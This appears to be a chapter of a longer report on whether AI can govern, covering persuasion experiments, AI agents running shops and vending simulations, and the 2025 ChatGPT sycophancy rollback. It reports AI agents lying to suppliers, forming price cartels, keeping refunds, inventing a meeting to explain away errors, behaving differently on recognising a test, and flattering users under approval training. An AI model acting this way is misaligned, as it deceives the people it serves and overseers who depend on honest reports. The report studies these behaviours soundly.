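The researchers recruited increasingly skilled opponents, starting with 132 ordinary people from a recruitment website. They then held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people tried to persuade strangers over 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions and 11 had won continental championships. The last group were canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically each held about 10,000 conversations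 with the public.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | No preparation; £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 conversations in the tournament; £24 an hour plus about £8 per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues; £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
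| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations; £30 an hour plus about £8.50 per conversation | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool; £30 an hour plus about £10 per conversation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every group except the first also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Payments per conversation rose with how well a persuader did relative to the AI. The debaters chose the issues by voting for the stances they expected to argue best.

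The AI was more persuasive than every human group, and its lead held on all ten issues. The researchers found no individual who was reliably better. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters, which was 4 points below the AI. Among people who had opposed the stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

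The coaching tested whether debaters could learn from the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their own earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

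### Slowing the AI down

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied with 294 words in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a version that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its replies about as short as the debaters'.

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way. The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while the unrestricted one made about 37. The conversations had as many exchanges as before, so the AI did not win simply by keeping people talking.

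This result suggests that the AI had no rhetorical technique that a champion debater lacks, and that much of its lead came from the volume of text it produced. But volume is an advantage wherever people communicate in writing, and coaching cannot make a human write 300 words in a second. The experiment also favoured the AI in small ways, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting and did not let human persuaders start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign office with prepared answers would face neither restriction.

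The experiments covered only written persuasion between strangers, and none of the human persuaders was recruited as a politician. Political leaders do a lot of their persuading in speech, to audiences who already know them. Speech would remove much of the AI's speed advantage, because people will not listen to a voice that talks five times as fast as a debater.

### Giving money, and forgetting

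The fourth experiment measured persuasion through donations, which cost participants money, unlike changing a rating on a scale. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

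Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

This is better evidence than a survey answer, although a £1 windfall is a small stake. Information may also affect people's actions differently from their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work by members of the same team in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take real political action. The donation test therefore used a different instruction from the opinion experiments.

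In September 2026, about ten months after most of the political conversations, the team contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people from the political experiments who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably influenced a new choice about £1 about four and a half months later.

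The effect of a single conversation is therefore detectable for months but too small to sustain anyone's authority. However, an AI system in government might talk to the same citizen or minister every week, and the follow-up could not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The duration of one argument's effect also does not show how people's reliance on an adviser changes over repeated conversations.

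### Persuading voters about candidates

Voters often hold policy opinions loosely but usually have firmer views about who should lead the country. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change voters' preferences between candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. They randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations shifted preferences by more than researchers typically observe from video advertisements.

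The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities, which fits the finding that information persuades. Nature Asia (2025), the Asian site of the journal's publisher, reports that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in the information the models contain, and point out that it happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. A party or ministry could therefore tell a model to be truthful and still get inaccurate claims.

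Of these experiments, this one most resembles the choice of a ruler. But the AI campaigned for human candidates, who would have held any power it helped to win.

### From experiment to politics

These experiments barely measure trust in the AI system itself. None of them had an AI argue that it should hold office or that a minister should obey it. In the contest with human experts, the participants did not know that they were talking to a machine, so their changes of opinion cannot show growing trust in AI.

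The scenario would require less extrapolation from the results if a politician or supplier wanted to promote the AI system, because the system would not need to argue for its own promotion. They could use a persuasive chatbot to defend the system's policies one at a time, and a public that agreed with most of those policies might object less to the system's authority. This is speculation, but each step resembles something the experiments showed.

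Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, doubts in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that results like these will carry over to elections. He argues that political views are hard to change, that persuasive messages compete for scarce attention, and that people will discount an AI they dislike as they already discount hostile newspapers. He adds that the participants were paid to talk to the models.

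The researchers accept much of this. In the first study, they call the need for long conversations perhaps the most important obstacle to persuasion in practice, because it is unclear how many people would have such conversations outside a survey. Their data weaken the objection a little, since participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet stayed for seven on average. However, they had already set aside time for a survey, unlike someone whom a campaign interrupts on the way to work.

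Scarce attention is less of an obstacle for an AI that persuades its users within government than for one that must persuade the electorate. An official who asks a chatbot how to cut hospital waiting lists has chosen the conversation and will read the answer. But the experimenters told their models to argue for a fixed conclusion as persuasively as they could. Users do not normally ask for that, and an adviser that only answers questions may have a smaller effect.

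Simon is more worried that careless use of AI by governments and the news media will reduce trust in those institutions. He notes that people in many countries already view such uses negatively and expect AI to make these institutions worse. If he is right, a government that handed decisions to an AI would face a suspicious public from the start. But a general loss of trust could also help an AI win support without being competent to govern, because it might appeal to people who have given up on politicians.

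### When people think the AI is biased

Political opponents of an AI system would attack it, and some of those attacks would succeed. In the experiment behind the falls in trust described earlier, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how an accusation of bias affects an AI's ability to persuade. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Each person discussed such a view for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' position without inventing evidence.

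Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about political donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him beside a leading politician from that party. People who read no warning reduced their agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The reduction was 0.93 points after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, which was 28% smaller than with no warning. Among people who had held the view strongly, the share who abandoned it completely fell from 34% to 22%.

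The warned participants stayed engaged, and those given the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. A general caution that AI systems can be biased, with no party named, had no detectable effect. People seem to have resisted because they thought the AI favored the opposing party, and not simply because they thought it might be wrong.

A warning of a few sentences, designed to discredit the model, reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. That is a considerable loss, and party leaders who repeated the charge for months might achieve more. Still, almost three-quarters of the effect remained, so people can evidently be persuaded by a source they have reason to suspect. This makes the AI harder to resist, but it also shows that a chatbot can keep persuading people even when their trust in chatbots falls. A ruling AI could win many arguments and remain unpopular.

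### Whether persuasiveness is evidence of competence

If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, people have a reasonable case for being impressed by it. A speaker who can give dozens of relevant facts about hospital funding probably knows more about it than one who can give three. People who respond to those facts are responding to knowledge, which is part of competence. On this view, a system that knew nothing would be unlikely to win over the public.

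Some of the evidence supports the idea that persuasiveness and accuracy improve together. Among the models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. In the contest with human experts, some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the humans they beat, although others were far less accurate.

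The fall in accuracy weakens the case, because it means a more persuasive model may be less reliable. The two versions of GPT-4o are the clearest example. Anyone who chose between them by how convincing they were would have picked the one that made more false claims. In terms of the earlier model of trust, that version made a better impression but had worse results on accuracy.

Listeners mostly did not notice the false claims, so they could not correct for them. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether the other side had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones, so it was not a reliable sign that the persuader had been right. The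 total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Restricting the AI to slower, shorter replies did not reduce what the models knew, but its persuasive effect dropped by 4.2 points. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100 in each case. A minister who compared a fast system with a slow one in this way would have mistaken a difference in output for a difference in ability.

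A good argument is weaker evidence of a speaker's competence the more often incompetent speakers can produce one. Suppose that half of all candidates for a post are competent, and that 90% of the competent ones and 30% of the incompetent ones argue well. A candidate who argues well is then competent with a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If AI allows 80% of the incompetent candidates to argue well, and the competent ones argue as well as before, the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, which is barely above the 50% for a candidate chosen at random.

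The accuracy figures describe factual claims made in a debate, which is a narrow test of a system's ability to advise and an even narrower test of its ability to govern. Someone can know how long patients wait without knowing how to shorten the queue. The experiments did not require the models to set a budget, carry out a decision or recover from a mistake, so they do not show how well such a system would manage an organisation.

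## How well AI runs an organisation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, have let AI agents run small businesses since early 2025. A shop is much simpler than a ministry because it has one main aim and its owner can check the results in the accounts. An agent that can't run a shop is unlikely to govern well, but running a shop successfully demonstrates only some of the skills needed to govern.

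### The shop in Anthropic's office

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* described the first of these trials. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius by the staff, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The model was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

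Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web and exchange messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also write notes, which it needed because the full record of the business was too long to process at once. Employees of Andon Labs did the physical work for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesalers, without telling Claudius.

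The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, which had become a running joke among the staff, and priced them below cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that staff could get for free from a fridge beside the shop, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist.

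Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, any item priced less than a third above cost loses money. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius praised the point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes. Someone who read only its replies would have thought that it had learned from the mistake, but within days it was offering the codes again.

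On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected, it recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. It then gave staff this false explanation for its failure. They knew it was false because they worked in the same building, but most citizens would not be that close to an AI system in a ministry.

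Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual products and refused orders for harmful ones. Anthropic still concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought that better tools and newer models could fix many of its faults.

### Newer models and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) supports much of that. The company replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It added software for tracking customers and orders, a display of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. By the end of this phase, the business rarely had a loss-making week and had expanded to New York and London.

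A requirement to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from more capable models.

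Anthropic also put Claudius under a chief executive, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash, to set targets and enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. However, Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the business more per item than a discount. It turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash's management.

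Cash, the supervisor, and Claudius, the shopkeeper, ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so Cash often missed what Claudius had missed. The same problem could arise on a larger scale if several ministries relied on one system. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise, worked out better. Anthropic credits this partly to the clear division of work between that agent and Claudius.

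### A manager that is easy to persuade

Even the improved agents accepted claims that a cautious human manager would have checked. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, Claudius accepted one employee's claim, made without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". After further suggestions, it announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

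Another employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance. Cash welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions, then cancelled the plan when a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic lent a version of the business to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested it more aggressively. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters manipulated the system into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

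Being easy to persuade is a serious fault in anyone who governs, because officials spend much of their time with people who want a permit, a subsidy or an exemption. An AI system that yields to a confident story will favour whoever tells one. If the system is also very persuasive, it may defend the favour to the public better than the person who asked for it could. Human officials give in to lobbyists too, but a lobbyist who found wording that worked on one copy of a model could use it in every office that had the same model.

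A governor should still be open to correction. Cash was right to change course over the onions, because what its colleague told it was true and relevant. But the agents gave way to false claims almost as easily as to true ones. Anthropic suspects this was because they had been trained to be helpful, and so acted like a friend who wants to be nice.

### A simulated year in business

A real shop is slow to run and hard to compare with another, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, bargains with them by email and keeps the machine stocked. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged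 over several runs.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which models operate competing machines at the same location and can email each other. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how models behaved in both versions. The table shows some of the leading scores from late September 2026 alongside this behaviour.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
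| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods that it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |

These scores are much higher than those of early 2026, when TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. The best score almost doubled within the year.

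Skilled people could probably still do much better. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Astra earned about a quarter of that. Ordinary managers who took the test might also fall well short of the estimate. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, which shows them rising by $822 a month. At that pace, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though progress may not be linear.

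Newer models do not always score higher. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. According to Andon Labs, as relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that describes it. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly.

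Fable 5.2's low rank may therefore partly reflect how it behaves when it detects signs of a test. This is a problem for any government that wants to try out a system before relying on it, because a model that can detect a trial may act better or worse in office.

The dishonesty in the table was often deliberate. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The models also broke promises. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the competing models and soon sold below it. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate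 bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters".

The models' instructions made their year-end bank balance the only measure of performance, so honesty and customer satisfaction counted only if they affected that balance. Similarly, a health ministry that judged a system only on the length of its waiting list might find that patients had been removed from the list without being treated. But Astra came first without lying, so a high score did not require dishonesty.

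Claudius gave away too much, and several later models cheated the people they dealt with. A developer that trains an agent to resist requests for discounts may get one that also refuses legitimate refunds. Governing requires telling legitimate requests from unjustified ones, and a bank balance is a poor measure of that skill.

### A shop with human staff

*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since published a third business experiment, a marketplace. Andon Labs began a closer test of management on 10 April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a real shop on a busy San Francisco street. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a payment card, and told it to make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the brand, stock,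 prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

Luna could do many parts of the job. It found contractors, commissioned the renovation, wrote the job advertisements and interviewed applicants. But mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*. Luna also kept ordering candles of every size and scent, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale.

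The AI running the shop made some confident statements that were wrong. According to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026), it told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop does not sell tea. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that, soon after the opening, the AI also said it could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Four months after the opening, the shop had not made a profit.

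The losses are hard to interpret. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, puts the early loss at about $13,000 and the rent at $7,500 a month. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to a reporter's account quoted by Slashdot. If the rent came out of that budget, five months of it would explain $37,500 of the $40,000 decline. Many new shops lose money at first, and Andon Labs did not open a comparison shop with a human manager. Sonnet 4.6 was also far from the most capable model available by then.

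Luna's handling of staff shows more clearly how well it can manage. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human manager would probably have acted much sooner. He added that the case did not show that AI is harsher on employees.

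The staff also compensated for Luna's errors. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignored an instruction to check the back room because it would have left the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility over time off. Civil servants might similarly correct an AI minister's orders without telling anyone, which would make the system look more competent than it was.

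Andon Labs, the trial's organiser, has a commercial interest in attention. It now offers other companies a platform for running their operations with agents, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop other than marketing. But the company has published embarrassing failures as well as successes, and screens in the shop show visitors its takings.

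### What governing demands beyond a shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs appointed these agents as an experiment, so none of them won its position by persuading anyone. The companies could tell from the accounts how the agents were doing, so the trials test competence under unusually good feedback. They also cover only part of what a government has to do.

A government has to pursue conflicting aims. Making housing cheaper, for example, may reduce the value of homes people already own, and there is no common unit for weighing that loss against the benefit of cheaper housing. Vending-Bench and Andon Market avoid this difficulty by setting profit as the goal. The unpaid refunds suggest that a model may neglect an aim its instructions leave out, but neither trial scores how well a model balances competing interests.

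Ministers also work mainly through other people, who have their own interests and know things the minister does not. Project Vend and Andon Market both involve some delegation, and Andon Market includes human staff, but Luna started with two sales assistants. A large ministry has thousands of employees, many of whom never meet the minister. Neither trial scored delegation, so the evidence on it is anecdotal.

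These tests do not measure legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of a government's right to decide even when a decision goes against them. A customer who dislikes the prices at Andon Market can shop elsewhere, but a taxpayer cannot choose another tax authority. The only related event is the mistaken election, in which Claudius declared Mihir the winner without checking that anyone had voted for him.

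Vending-Bench tests whether a model can keep its plans consistent over thousands of messages while running a simulated vending business for a year. But the model sees its sales every day and can change a price the next morning, whereas the results of public policy often arrive slowly. The simulation also ends on a fixed date, so a model that cheats its suppliers in the last month escapes the consequences.

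These tests cover dealing with adversaries better than any other part of governing. Vending-Bench includes dishonest suppliers, and both Anthropic's staff and the newspaper's reporters tried hard to exploit Claudius. But the staff and reporters stood to gain only snacks and metal cubes. Companies that bid for public contracts, the field Albania assigned to its AI minister, have far more to gain and can hire specialists to find a system's weaknesses.

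### Evidence that AI can manage well

Agents can now sustain much longer and larger projects than running a vending machine. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of an experiment in which an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents that wrote, tested and reviewed the code. The prototype runs on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and login screen. Few human managers delegate on this scale, but the workers were AI agents with no interests of their own, and anyone could check whether the computer started.

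METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's later measurements showed faster growth. These are mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success. A 50% success rate would be far too low for running a pension system, though a government could use such an agent to write drafts that people check.

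Forecasting is closer to a minister's work, because choosing a policy requires some idea of its effects. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public contest in predicting world events, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth, ahead of most human entrants. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, still outperformed the best language models. It projected that the models might catch up around the end of 2026. Both results predate the current models, which may well do better.

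A system that predicts as well as the best human forecasters would be valuable to a government, because it would predict the course of a war or an economy better than most ministers can. But forecasting contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, whereas a minister has to know what would happen under each available policy. Only one of those policies will be carried out, so nobody can directly score the predictions about the others.

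Rankings of AI systems vary even among tests of business skills. On AutomationBench, which measures the ability to complete business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Astra scored 41.4%. Astra had led Vending-Bench in September, and Fable 5.2 later came twelfth on that test. A government that chose an AI adviser by its score on one of these tests could get a system that does much worse on another.

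An AI system can be worth using without matching the best humans. After the first, unprofitable phase of Project Vend, Anthropic wrote that AI middle managers would only have to compete with human performance at a lower cost. The same applies to AI in public offices that work badly or have too few staff.

### Whether persuasion comes first

Sam Altman predicted in October 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. If he is right, there will be a period in which AI systems can win support for decisions they are not competent to make.

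Other people expect the first superhuman AI systems to excel in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, but not to be especially persuasive. A computer can verify a formal proof or test a program without human help, so a developer can train a model on enormous numbers of attempts and reward only the correct ones. Persuasion also gives fairly quick feedback, but it has to come from people or from a model that imitates their reactions.

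The evidence from 2026 offers some support to both sides. By June, AI had overtaken champion debaters in written conversations. In November, TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reported Anthropic's claims that Fable 5.2 had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in black hole physics. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, but formalising such a long and difficult proof takes a great deal of expert work.

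Strictly speaking, the two predictions do not conflict, because Altman compared persuasion with general intelligence, and a model can be superhuman at mathematics without being superhuman at most other things. His prediction therefore depends on how well AI does broad, untidy work, such as running an organisation.

Claude Opus 4.6 has been tested on both persuasion and running a business, which allows a rough comparison. In the donation experiment, it raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did. On Vending-Bench, it earned about an eighth of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could. With some reservations, these results support Altman's view that AI will outdo people at persuasion before it does at general tasks. The persuasion experiment compared the model with real people, while the business test compares it with an estimate. The model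 also persuaded people in typed conversations, where an AI limited to the debaters' writing speed and message length was no more persuasive than they were. Whether persuasion comes "well before", as Altman expects, can't be judged until AI has caught up at general tasks.

The gap is probably temporary for work like shopkeeping, because mistakes show up in the accounts within days and developers can build simulations to train and test their models. Anthropic did not train a special model to run its shop, but the business improved as general models and tools improved. Progress in fields where results are easy to check might carry over to government in the same way, because both need planning and careful reasoning.

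AI may take longer to become competent at work whose results take years to appear, or where people disagree about what counts as success, because developers have less to train on and nobody can easily confirm that a new model is better than the last one. Agents could soon be competent at much of a government's routine work, such as processing claims and answering letters, because it gives quick feedback. Setting priorities, designing long-term reforms and preparing for rare emergencies don't give quick feedback, and a country needs a competent leader most for these decisions.

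## What training for user approval did to ChatGPT in April 2025

Developers can learn immediately whether users like a piece of advice, even when its results take years to appear. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on such reactions, and in April 2025 it released a version that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers in the persuasion experiments deliberately trained some of their chatbots to change minds, but OpenAI did not intend to make ChatGPT flatter users. The episode therefore shows how ordinary product development can make a system more pleasing without making it better.

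### How the update reached the public

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company makes these updates. Staff first train the model on examples of good answers, then adjust it towards responses that score highly. The score combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and user approval. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

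The April update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably added to the shift. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports the weights of the reward signals or how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

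Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through standard tests in subjects such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company tracks how they rate and use it. These users seemed to like the model. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for a while, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good results, and it launched the model because users had liked it.

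OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By OpenAI's account, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

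The speed of the withdrawal suggests that a pleasing but faulty system can be easy to remove. The old version was ready, one company controlled every copy, and users complained in public. But the flattery was also obvious, and a model that flattered people half as much might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

Users in the A/B test liked the update but the public objected to it, perhaps because a single flattering answer is pleasant and the pattern becomes obvious only over many conversations. OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time fits this explanation. The company's posts show that users' approval led it to release a model that it judged a mistake four days later, but they contain no accuracy figures, so they do not show that the update made ChatGPT wrong more often.

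### Why looking right pays

Training on approval can go wrong even if everyone involved does their job. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things a developer might reward. The first is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, which is too expensive to check at the scale training needs. The second is the approval of ordinary raters, who are in a hurry and miss subtle errors. The third is a reward model's prediction of that approval, which developers usually rely on because it is cheaper.

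The language model learns from the reward model, which has learned to imitate the raters' judgments, including their mistakes. Answers with errors that raters notice score badly and become rarer, but a wrong answer that looks right to them scores as well as a correct one. On a hard question, it may also be easier for a model to make its answer look better than to find the right one.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) model mathematically how training affects answers to users who reveal a false belief. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(β × reward), where β is how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With the usual kind of reward model, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the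 second.

In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time before training and corrects it otherwise. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1), training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5^β. The table shows how often the model agrees after training.

| Raters' preference | Gentle training (β = 1) | Hard training (β = 5) |
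|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer the agreeing answer | 39% | 76% |
| 60% prefer the correction | 22% | 5% |

Training can thus turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong habit in the model. Where raters prefer correction, the same training makes the model more honest. Firm knowledge also limits the shift toward agreement. If the model had started out correcting the user 99% of the time, the hard training in the first row would have raised its rate of agreement only to about 7%.

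Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models give higher scores to sycophantic answers, using factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

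They also suggest that the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a misconception will tend to approve of a response that repeats it. They did not test this. If this is right, thumbs-up buttons are an especially poor source of reward, since the person who presses one is nearly always the person who asked.

### An early demonstration and its critics

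Wen and colleagues tested whether models trained on approval mislead real people. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. For the first task, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which option was correct. For the second, they recruited 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

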